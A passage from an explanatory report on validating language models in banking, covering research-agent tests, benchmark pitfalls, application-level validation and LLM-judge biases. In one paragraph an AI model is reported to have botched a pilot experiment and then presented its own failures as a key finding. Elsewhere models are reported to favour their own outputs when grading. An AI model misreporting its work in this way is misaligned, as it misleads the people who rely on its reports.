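| Verdicts that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |

A bank that chose the more consistent of the two models would have picked the worse one. The fixed-list model blocked permitted actions in 40 of 107 requests, and it usually blocked them again when given the same request. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that no measure based on agreement can detect errors of this kind.

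### Liu's test of research agents

The tasks so far came with rules or source documents. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) asked agents to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough. Finance researchers have long looked for variables that forecast stock returns, but many apparent discoveries fail on new data. Liu simulated the data and so knew which samples contained a real predictor.

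Liu used 350 samples, each with 700 months of returns and eight unnamed candidate predictors. In 110 of them, nothing predicted returns. In others, one candidate explained up to 1% of the variance in returns, a weak signal. The agent could write code and try out models in up to 40 steps. It then had to say whether its forecast would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional statistical test on the same data. It checks each of the eight candidates, plus the average return over the past year, and requires stronger evidence to correct for running nine tests. Without that correction, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive in 37% of samples (1 − 0.95⁹).

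The table shows how often each agent reported that its forecast would win. For the columns headed "5% rule", Liu added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to report success only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for everything it had tried.

| | No signal | No signal, 5% rule | 1% signal | 1% signal, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
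| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 0% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | not tested | 44% | not tested |
| Conventional test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

When the agents used their own standards, they reported success in 16% to 44% of the samples that contained no signal. The conventional test gave a false positive in 8% of them, above its nominal rate of 5%, and these samples happened to contain unusually many misleading candidates.

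Opus and Terra also found more of the real signals than the test did, but any method that accepts weaker evidence will find more. To compare the agents with the test fairly, Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false positives as each agent. After that adjustment, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better or worse than the test at detecting the 1% signal, while Qwen3-32B, an open model, was clearly worse.

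Liu ran 40 of the samples three times, half of them without a signal and half with the 1% signal. For the commercial agents, all three runs reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of samples. For Qwen3-32B, they did so in 45% of the samples without a signal and 15% of those with one. Three random yes-or-no answers with even odds would match 25% of the time. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because an agent that usually answers "no" will often give the same answer three times by chance. If Sol had ignored the data and reported success at random in 16% of runs, three runs would still have matched about 60% of the time. Each group had only 20 samples, so one sample changes a percentage by 5 points.

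A single sentence about earlier research had a larger effect than rerunning the task. In a separate set of 160 samples, Liu told the agents that prior research pointed to a real signal, told them that forecasting was very unlikely to work, or told them neither. Opus reported success in 61% of samples after the encouraging sentence and 32% after the discouraging one. The figures were 59% and 19% for Sol, and 87% and 34% for Terra. Some of Terra's models had exploited repeated patterns in this data set, but a 42-point difference remained when Liu counted all of those runs against the effect. The encouraging sentence also produced more false positives. Analysts who mention the result they hope for in a prompt may therefore make the agent more likely to report it.

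The 5% rule cut false positives to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed many more real signals. For Opus this tradeoff looks reasonable, since it detected 45% of the signals and a conventional test with the same false positive rate would detect about 39%. Sol and Terra became far too strict. They detected 6% and 15% of the signals, respectively, while a conventional test with a 1% false positive rate would detect about 25%.

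These percentages can change between runs. OpenAI can change the models behind the names Sol and Terra, so Liu reran both without the rule as a check. On the same 80 samples with the 1% signal, Terra's detection rate fell from 84% to 71%. Chance or an unannounced update could explain the drop.

Asking the agents how confident they were did not help much. When the three commercial agents predicted success, they put its probability at 59% to 69% on average, but their forecasts beat the benchmark only 35% to 48% of the time over the next 360 months.

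Liu suggests letting the agent build the forecast, then testing it with a fixed rule outside the agent, on data the agent has not seen. In a trial, this kept false positives at or below 5%, but with the commercial agents it detected only 25% to 28% of the 1% signals. The simulated data held at most one simple predictor, so agents might do better where the pattern is more complicated. The error rates shouldn't be applied to credit memos or complaints. In that work too, though, an agent without a stated standard of evidence will probably apply its own, which the bank hasn't seen and which a stray sentence can change.

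### Stable averages and unstable cases

Other experiments seem to show much less variation. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 660 questions on financial knowledge, 855 calculation problems and 60 programming tasks. The researchers ran three models on it three times each at temperature 0.7. On the questions and calculations, the standard deviation of each model's average score was below half a percentage point. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86.0%, 85.5% and 86.4% of the knowledge questions right.

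In five of the six sets of three scores, the second run is exactly 0.5 points below the first and the third is exactly 0.9 points above the second. Independent random runs rarely produce the same differences so often, which is a reason for some caution about the figures.

Even if the scores are accurate, they are averages, and a stable average is compatible with a lot of change underneath. Suppose that a lender's model handles 1,000 loan applications. It always approves 500 of them and always refuses 300. The remaining 200 are close calls, which it approves half the time. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that it approves application *i*, and the draws are independent, then

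standard deviation of the approval rate = √(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *N*

expected share of applicants whose outcome differs between two runs = 2 × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *N*

Here the sum is 200 × 0.25 = 50, which gives the 60% approval rate a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If a manager reran the whole batch, about 100 of the 1,000 applicants would get a different answer the second time. But the manager would see approval rates of something like 59.4% and then 60.5%, and would reasonably call the model stable. With 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.07 points, but 10% of applicants would still get a different answer.

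Real tests show the same pattern to very different degrees. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of 200 questions about chemistry software, GPT-5.1's average score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and its answers to 59% of the questions switched between right and wrong over four runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a grading model whose accuracy on a set of chemistry answers had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points over five runs. Only 2.9% of its verdicts changed, all of them cases where the model's own probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

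Averages also hide the effects of small changes to the input. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the questions usually moved average accuracy by less than 5 points, partly because the models lost some right answers and gained others. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that gains and losses also offset each other when the researchers added irrelevant text.

Four runs per case are too few to reliably identify close calls, the cases a model could easily decide either way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) looked for close calls by having a DeepSeek model decide each request four times, then selected 65 requests that the model had approved one, two or three times. When the model decided each of these 34 more times, only 24 of the 65 still had an approval rate between 25% and 75%. Chance explains much of the difference, since a request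 that the model approves 90% of the time has about a one in three probability of looking like a close call after four runs.

AI tools can also give the same résumé different scores. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), AI tools scored identical résumés repeatedly. The standard deviation was close to 0% of the average score for some tools, but it was 29.5% for the least stable one, on a résumé from an underqualified candidate. If that candidate's average were 40 out of 100, neither 28 nor 52 would be an unusual score. An employer with a cut-off of 50 would then interview or reject the same person depending on the run.

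A lender needs average stability to forecast how many loans it will make, but the average is irrelevant to an applicant, who gets one decision. If she is one of the 200 close calls, a second run would have given her a different answer half the time, and somebody with an identical file may have got the loan. The reasons that the lender must give her for a refusal may explain why her application was close, but the letter will not mention that chance decided the rest. If the lender lets people reapply, the system rewards persistence instead of creditworthiness, because such an applicant has an 87.5% chance of at least one approval in three tries.

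Fixing the seed or the numerical software would produce the same answer every time, but that answer would be just as arbitrary. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running important decisions several times and requiring the results to agree. Taking a majority vote of three runs instead mainly helps when the runs already tend to agree. A verdict that appears in 90% of single runs would win 97% of the votes, but one that appears in 50% would still win only 50%.

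Sending every case with a split result to a loan officer makes better use of the extra runs. In the example, with three runs per application, she would receive about 150 of the 1,000 files. The other 50 close calls would get the same verdict three times by chance and be treated as clear.

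## Tests with known answers, and what a validation needs beyond them

To check whether a model's answers are right, a tester needs questions with known answers, because repeated runs cannot show this. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so testers can give different models the same test.

### One question about a company filing

Suppose a benchmark author wants to test whether models can read annual reports. She picks a company's filing for 2025 and asks, "What was the company's free cash flow in 2025?" Free cash flow is roughly the cash a business has left after paying for its buildings and equipment. The filing shows $412 million of cash from operations and $97 million spent on property and equipment, so she records $315 million as the answer.

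A second expert answers the question without seeing her answer and gets $297 million, because he also subtracts $18 million of lease payments, as some analysts do. Both answers are defensible, so the author rewrites the question to state the formula. The question now has one right answer, but it is easier because the model no longer has to detect that the term has more than one meaning.

Next she needs a scoring rule. "$315 million" and "$0.315 billion" should both count as correct, so her software converts each answer to a number and accepts anything within 0.5% of hers. The rule rejects $297 million, but it accepts $315 million even if the model got there by adding up the wrong lines.

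Longer answers need a different rule. Gulati, Singhania and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models*, checked the numbers in AI-written stock analyses against company filings. They define

accuracy = *C* / *N*

where *N* is the number of numerical claims that somebody can check and *C* is the number that match the filings. An analysis with 19 correct numbers out of 20 scores 95%, while a thin one with three correct numbers out of three scores 100%. They therefore score completeness separately, as the share of the required components that the answer covers. The formulas are more useful than the results. SuperInvesting, the product in the paper's title, came first, and the paper gives the number of questions as "95+" in one place and 71 in another.

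Authors also decide which questions to keep. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes CNFinBench, a Chinese financial benchmark with 11,947 single questions and 321 longer conversations. Language models drafted 70% of the questions and senior financial experts wrote the rest. The team then tested three models on each question and dropped those that all three got right. This keeps the test hard enough to separate good models from better ones. But a model that scores 60% on the remaining questions would not necessarily get 40% of a bank's everyday questions wrong, because this filter is most likely to have removed everyday questions.

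### Scores in late 2026

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* is a leading test of a financial analyst's core tasks. The models work as agents, and the leaderboard also shows what each attempt costs. The table gives some scores as of November 19, 2026.

| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | $4.83 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.6% | $5.85 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | $8.91 |
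| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.5% | $0.18 |
| 18 | Muse Ember | 63.8% | $0.06 |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.8% | $7.98 |

Even the best model falls short on about three tenths of the test. The ranking of the top eight models is much less informative, because they are within 2.3 points of one another. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 69% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests, because all the models face the same questions, but a bank could still learn very little from a one-point gap. The cost column is more helpful, since Inkling 2 Small comes within half a point of Claude Opus 5.5 at about a fiftieth of the price.

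GPT-6.2 Astra's 27th place is surprising for one of the strongest models available, and it ranks first on another test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a much harder benchmark that covers finance and quantitative trading along with fields like biology and chip design. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, since nine of the eleven fields in GDPx have little to do with finance. But a bank can't tell from a leaderboard which model is best for its work without checking what the leaderboard covers.

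Customer service needs another kind of test, because the agent has to follow company rules over several steps. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues had a language model play a customer with a request, such as returning an order. The agent being tested had a written company policy and could change records in a database. It passed if it left the database in the right state and gave the customer the required information.

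Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^*k* (read "pass hat *k*"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. Developers more often quote pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of success at task *i* and the attempts are independent, then

pass^*k* = average of *p*ᵢ^*k* over all tasks

pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over all tasks

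GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those scores are long out of date, but pass^8 is still useful because two agents with the same average can differ greatly on it. For example, one refund agent might have a 75% chance of handling any request correctly, while another always succeeds with three quarters of the requests and always fails with the rest.

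| | 75% chance on every request | Always right on 75% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75% | 75% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 99.6% | 75% |
| Four successes in four (pass^4) | 31.6% | 75% |

A vendor that quotes pass@4 would make the erratic agent look nearly perfect. That figure only makes sense if somebody checks all four attempts and picks the good one, which a customer waiting for a refund cannot do. The bank should prefer the other agent because it can find out which requests that agent gets wrong and send them to staff, whereas the erratic agent might fail on any request.

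Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* presents a newer test of this kind. The test covers support, finance, HR and three other business functions, and gives agents 47 software tools. It scores the final state of the records against fixed criteria, without an LLM judge. Fixed criteria reliably catch a $35 refund sent to the wrong account, but they catch a misleading message to the customer only if someone wrote a criterion for it.

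### How a high score can mislead

One danger is contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. If a website lists the free cash flow question with its answer, a model could answer "$315 million" without reading the filing.

Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned about 1,000 new problems that closely matched a popular public benchmark and gave models both sets. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to have larger drops. Many of the leading models showed little sign of the effect. A bank can use the same method by writing questions about filings that companies published after the vendor trained the model.

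Keeping the questions secret also helps. Vals AI labels its finance test as proprietary, which should make leaks less likely but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions. Developers can still train a model on very similar tasks, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare to coaching a high school student specifically for the SAT.

A benchmark can also become too easy, or saturated, and this has happened to some very hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-3. On a test of 200 questions, the difference between 98% and 99% is two questions, so two mistakes in the answer key would matter just as much. The evaluation organisation METR has the same problem with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues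 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities relevant to AI research as both growing quickly and "getting harder to measure". The finance tests above still leave plenty of room for higher scores.

The most important problem for a bank is weak construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure what its name suggests. The free cash flow question originally tested financial analysis. Once its author added the formula, it mostly tested whether a model can find two numbers and subtract them.

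Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examine three benchmarks meant to represent paid digital work. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that high scores would not mean that AI can do the whole job, because the tasks in all three are well defined and largely self-contained. An analyst writing a credit memo has to find out which documents exist, notice that one is out of date and decide whether to call the borrower, and a test that supplies the right documents doesn't measure these skills.

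Buyers often can't tell whether a benchmark is sound. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* on the latest benchmark reviews by the research organisation Epoch AI. The reviewers verified one benchmark, graded three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

### People grading real work

Epoch AI has also directly measured the gap between benchmarks and work by giving models tasks that its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported the first results in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and were graded on requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

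Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure because they would have rejected or returned every one of those outputs had a person submitted it. The missing 35% can also be the part that matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who relied on that write-up would have come away with a false belief about the models, however many other requirements the work met.

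In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they may be poor replacements for human graders.

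A tie on an index can hide large differences, because strengths in one field cancel out weaknesses in another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the index for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall because of a record score in mathematics, but it was 3 points behind in software engineering, and a bank that wants a model to summarise complaints needs neither skill.

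The size of the 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November comparison used about as many tasks as the October one, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and none is a credit memo. The result is therefore weak evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 would write better credit memos than GPT-6.2 Astra. It is much stronger evidence that an index cannot determine which model would, but a bank could find out by grading one or two dozen of its own memos in the same way.

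### Testing the whole application

Even a perfect test of the model would leave out most of the system a customer deals with. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot what it costs to replace a card abroad. The search retrieves last year's fee schedule, and the model summarises it accurately. The output filter passes the answer because it contains nothing offensive, and the rule that sends difficult questions to staff does not trigger because the answer looks confident. The customer gets the wrong price, and a benchmark of the model would not have detected the error.

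Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that banks should therefore validate the whole application, including the search, the prompts, the filters and the rules for passing a case to a person. They divide the validation into five areas: data, model design, performance, use and governance, and IT. The evidence should allow the bank to approve the application, approve it with conditions or reject it. They recommend that banks repeat targeted tests whenever they change a component, because a new model that scores higher on benchmarks may refuse different questions or use its tools less reliably.

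They also propose tracing errors to their source by replaying the same tasks with one component changed or held fixed. Suppose the fee chatbot answers 140 of 200 test questions correctly (70%). The validator then skips the search and gives the model the right page each time, and it answers 184 correctly (92%). Most of the errors came from the search, so a better model would fix at most the remaining 8%, unless it also made better use of bad search results. The 70% score alone would not have shown which component to repair.

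For agents that can act, Payzun and colleagues also want validators to read the record of each step, because an agent can reach a correct answer after using the wrong source or ignoring a limit on its permissions. The more an agent can change in the bank's systems, the more of these records somebody should inspect.

Payzun and colleagues work at Prometeia, which has experience validating such applications for financial institutions, so they have a commercial interest in thorough validation. Their paper also contains no experiment, but results from elsewhere support its main point. According to EconoTimes (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, depending on the software that connected the model to the test. Ding and colleagues tested 22 models on financial tasks and found that scores were 15.4 points lower on complete chains of steps than on single steps.

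Smaller differences in the set-up can matter too. In 2024, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an advertised score of 65% on a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but could not determine how, because testers often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used. A bank's own prompt and settings will differ from those used in either test.

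Benchmarks are still useful. Payzun and colleagues themselves recommend them for comparing models and for initial screening. Having people review every candidate model would take too long. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every one of 400 summaries, reviewing one model takes 133 hours of their time. Reviewing 38 models from the finance leaderboard would take one person almost three years. A public benchmark can cut the list to three in an afternoon, and it gives the bank a figure that the vendor's sales staff did not choose.

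Low scores are also more informative than high ones, so a benchmark is a reasonable basis for rejecting a model early but a poor one for approving it. A model that cannot subtract two numbers from a filing, even when given the formula, will almost certainly write unreliable credit memos, but a model that can may still write bad ones.

### A test plan for the complaint summaries

Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo set out what to test in the models that pass the screening. The developers run the tests, then independent validators review the results and run their own tests. Applied to the complaint tool, the plan starts with choosing which letters to test.

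Most banks have no reliable labels for what their letters are about, so the validator uses the grouping software mentioned earlier. It converts each letter into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups letters with similar numbers. She then draws a sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose she takes 100 letters from each of four groups, and reviewers find serious errors in the following numbers of summaries.

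| Group | Share of all letters | Letters sampled | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee disputes | 60% | 100 | 4 |
| Lost cards | 25% | 100 | 6 |
| Mortgage arrears | 13% | 100 | 10 |
| Bereavement | 2% | 100 | 30 |

There are 50 errors in 400 summaries, or 12.5%, but that overstates the overall error rate because bereavement letters are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of all letters gives 5.8%. A simple random sample would have produced roughly the same overall figure but would have included only about eight bereavement letters. If two of those eight summaries had been wrong, the error rate for that group could have been from 7% to 59%. With 100 bereavement letters, the range is about 21% to 39%, which is narrow enough to act on.

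The widow's letter would probably still end up among the fee disputes, since most of it is about a fee. The validator can make up for this by searching the archive for words like "died" and "funeral" and treating the matching letters as a separate group.

People then have to grade the summaries. Completeness is the hardest quality to judge, because nothing in a fluent summary shows what it omits. Reviewers should probably list the key points of each letter before they see the summary, so that they notice when one, such as the death, is missing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect human grading to become too expensive at scale and would allow automated metrics, including LLM judges, if the bank calibrates them against human grades.

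The next step is to compare the tool with alternatives, such as a larger model or software that copies out the most important sentences. The tools being compared should summarise the same letters, so that the result depends only on the letters where one fails and the other succeeds. If the generative tool alone fails on 10 letters and the copying software alone fails on 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 450.

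Robustness tests come next, using small changes such as the synonyms and spelling mistakes mentioned earlier. For a tool that retrieves documents, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggest reordering the retrieved passages, which should not change the answer.

The validator also looks for types of letters on which the tool does unusually badly, such as letters about bereavement, letters with very long sentences, or letters by people still learning English. This search easily produces false alarms. Suppose the tool has the same 6% error rate on every type of letter and the validator splits 400 letters into 20 groups of 20. There is a 44% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 20% or more by luck. Before restricting the tool, she should test it on new letters of the suspicious type and check whether the error rate is still high.

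For hallucinations, the plan lists several kinds of software that look for unsupported statements, but it always requires people to check a sample too, to find out how often the software is wrong. Toxicity tests use programs that detect offensive language, and if the tool produces too much of it, the bank may have to restrict the tool's use or filter its output. But if a customer writes that a member of staff used a racist insult, an accurate summary may have to repeat the insult, and a filter that blocks it would hide one of the most serious complaints the bank receives. The plan also covers privacy. Simple pattern-matching software can find card and social security numbers that a summary has copied from a letter.

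Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no results from using the plan and give no pass marks, so each bank has to set its own, preferably before it sees the error rates. In the example, the tool would pass if the bank allowed serious errors in up to 6% of all letters. If the bank allowed them in up to 10% of the letters in each group, staff would have to keep summarising the bereavement letters themselves.

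## Language models as graders, compared with human experts

Two reviewers need about 133 hours to grade 400 complaint summaries, and the bank has to pay for those hours again whenever the prompt or model changes. An LLM judge can do the job in minutes, but comparisons with experts suggest that it should first be calibrated against human grades, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend.

### From a rubric to a score

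A rubric splits the question "Is this a good summary?" into smaller ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, wrote rubrics for a test of how well models recognise legal compliance risks. Each test question has a list of points that the answer must include and a list of points that it must not. The judge receives the question, both lists and the answer, and marks each point true or false. Its prompt tells it to accept different wording but not vague or incomplete statements. Software then computes

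score = 0.6 × share of required points covered + 0.4 × share of prohibited points avoided

For the widow's letter, a bank might require four points: the disputed fee, her on-time payment, the two phone calls and her husband's death. It might prohibit two claims, that she paid late and that the bank promised a refund. A summary that leaves out only the death scores 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1 = 85%. That is too high for such a serious omission, so the bank should probably fail any summary that leaves out the death. A blank page would score 40% because it contains neither prohibited claim.

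Some language-model judges give marks out of ten or pick the better of two outputs. Their verdicts can vary between runs, as any generated text can. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), some verdicts from two judges changed even at temperature zero.

To calibrate a judge, people grade a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts, and the bank then compares the two sets of grades. The simplest comparison is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can mislead. If 90 of 100 summaries are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

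kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 0 for the judge that passes everything and 1 for perfect agreement. Two other figures are more useful to a bank. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

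### Length, order and model family

Judges also favour some outputs for reasons largely unrelated to quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four judges picked the better summary from each pair. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Not all of the drop is bias, since a longer summary can contain more of the important content, and the study had no human grades to separate the two effects.

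The effect of order is easier to test, because swapping two summaries cannot change which is better. With lengths controlled and ties not allowed, the judges chose a different summary after a swap in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would give 50%. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. The summaries were near-paraphrases, so there was little else to distinguish them, and the rate would probably be lower if one summary omitted an important fact, such as a death. These reversals fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could call a tie and had to assess each criterion before giving a verdict.

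The size of the order effect varies a lot between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference. A bank can find the affected verdicts by running each comparison in both orders. The second run is worthwhile because *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that verdicts matched the reference answer in 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of pairs where the verdict flipped.

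Judges may also favour models from their own family. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often prefers its own family's answers may belong to a family that writes good ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. They collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open models. Answers from the Yi family, for example, won 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. The average advantage was 6.7 percentage points, and it persisted when they controlled for human preferences. Familiarity may explain much of it, since each token of their own family's text was about twice as predictable to the judges.

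Not all language model judges prefer their own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families and found no such preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, did find one, and hiding the author's name reduced it by only about 8%.

### Five judges and 26 payment experts

The most relevant comparison with finance experts comes from the card company Visa. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models of late 2025 to describe five levels of merchant risk, from very low to very high, and name three types of business for each. A model might put grocery stores at the lowest level and betting at the highest.

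The same five models then graded all five sets of descriptions, including their own. The rubric had five criteria, each marked out of ten: accuracy, quality of the rationale, consistency, completeness and practical applicability. Each model graded each set ten times with the name of the model that wrote it and ten times without. Twenty-six research scientists and business staff from one payment network graded the same descriptions with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written each set.

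On average, the judges scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the experts did, or 0.43 points higher when the names were hidden. With names shown, scores were above the experts' average for 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and author. The table shows how each model graded its own work.

| Author of the texts | Experts' average | Model's grade for its own texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
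| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.08 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | +0.79 |

Self-preference explains only part of the gap, because the judges also scored one another's outputs about 0.4 points too high. Half a point matters when the experts' averages span little more than one point. If a bank set the pass mark at 8.5, two of the five sets would pass on the experts' scores, but four would pass if 0.46 were added to each score.

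Wang and colleagues attribute the accurate self-grades of GPT-5.1 and Claude to a more self-critical style, perhaps a product of their training. But the experts also liked these two models' texts best, which could explain part of the pattern, because high self-grades were then closer to the experts' scores. A judge that gave every text a 9 would overrate Claude's texts by only 0.12 points and GPT-5.1's by 0.19, but Gemini's by 0.80 and Grok's by 0.95.

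GPT-5.1 and Claude appeared to grade their own outputs too harshly, by 0.33 and 0.31 points, when compared with the other judges. The experts' grades showed that most of the other judges were too lenient. A bank that had calibrated its judge against a panel of models would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

The study had 26 graders, so chance differences between experts can't explain a gap of 0.46. It is a much weaker guide to other texts, because there were only five sets to grade, and running each judge ten times shows how much the judge varies without adding any texts.

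The experts' grades can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' risk levels with four years of transaction data. Claude's risk levels had the highest rank correlation with actual risk, at 0.77. GPT-5.1's texts received the second-highest grades from the experts, but its risk levels had only the fourth-highest correlation, at 0.56. Each correlation is based on 15 types of business, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

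### Closer agreement on narrower tasks

Other studies found that model judges agreed much more closely with people. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to mark numerical answers to questions about financial reports. The task was to check whether each answer matched a known figure, counting 0.146 and 14.6% as the same number. One of the researchers labelled 504 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. After weighting, the judge and the researcher agreed on 91.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the researcher on 90.0%.

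Even here, the two judges had similar agreement rates but made opposite errors. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the researcher accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the researcher rejected. Switching the judge from DeepSeek to Claude raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points. The study's significant comparisons all kept the same direction with both judges, so either judge could show which version of a model was better, but neither would be a safe source for a statement like "the tool is right 80% of the time".

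Zhang and colleagues checked their compliance judge against human grades on 36 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores averaged 0.026 higher than the human grades, and the average difference regardless of direction was 0.049. The correlation was 0.82. On a ten-point scale, the 0.026 difference would be 0.26 points, a bit more than half the gap in the Visa study, so the two results are closer than the raw figures suggest. A legal expert wrote the 36 responses, so the check doesn't show how well the judge grades text written by models. The study's legal experts never included prohibited content, which probably made 40% of the score the same for every response and left less room for the grades to differ.

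The task and the rubric probably explain much of the remaining difference. Scoring "practical applicability" from 0 to 10 takes far more personal judgment than checking whether a number matches a reference or whether an answer mentions a required point. Someone who has worked in fraud prevention will also notice gaps that a fluent text conceals. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which model judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that required expert knowledge. But the human graders also differed between studies, and one researcher applying written rules may read them much as the model judge does, while 26 practitioners bring their own standards. Grading the same texts with both kinds of rubric would settle the question, but nobody in these studies did so.

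A bank can still use the narrower kind of rubric if reviewers list the key points of each letter in its test set. Live letters arrive without such a list, so in monitoring the judge also has to identify what the summary should have included. This is harder than the task it was calibrated on.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

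true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

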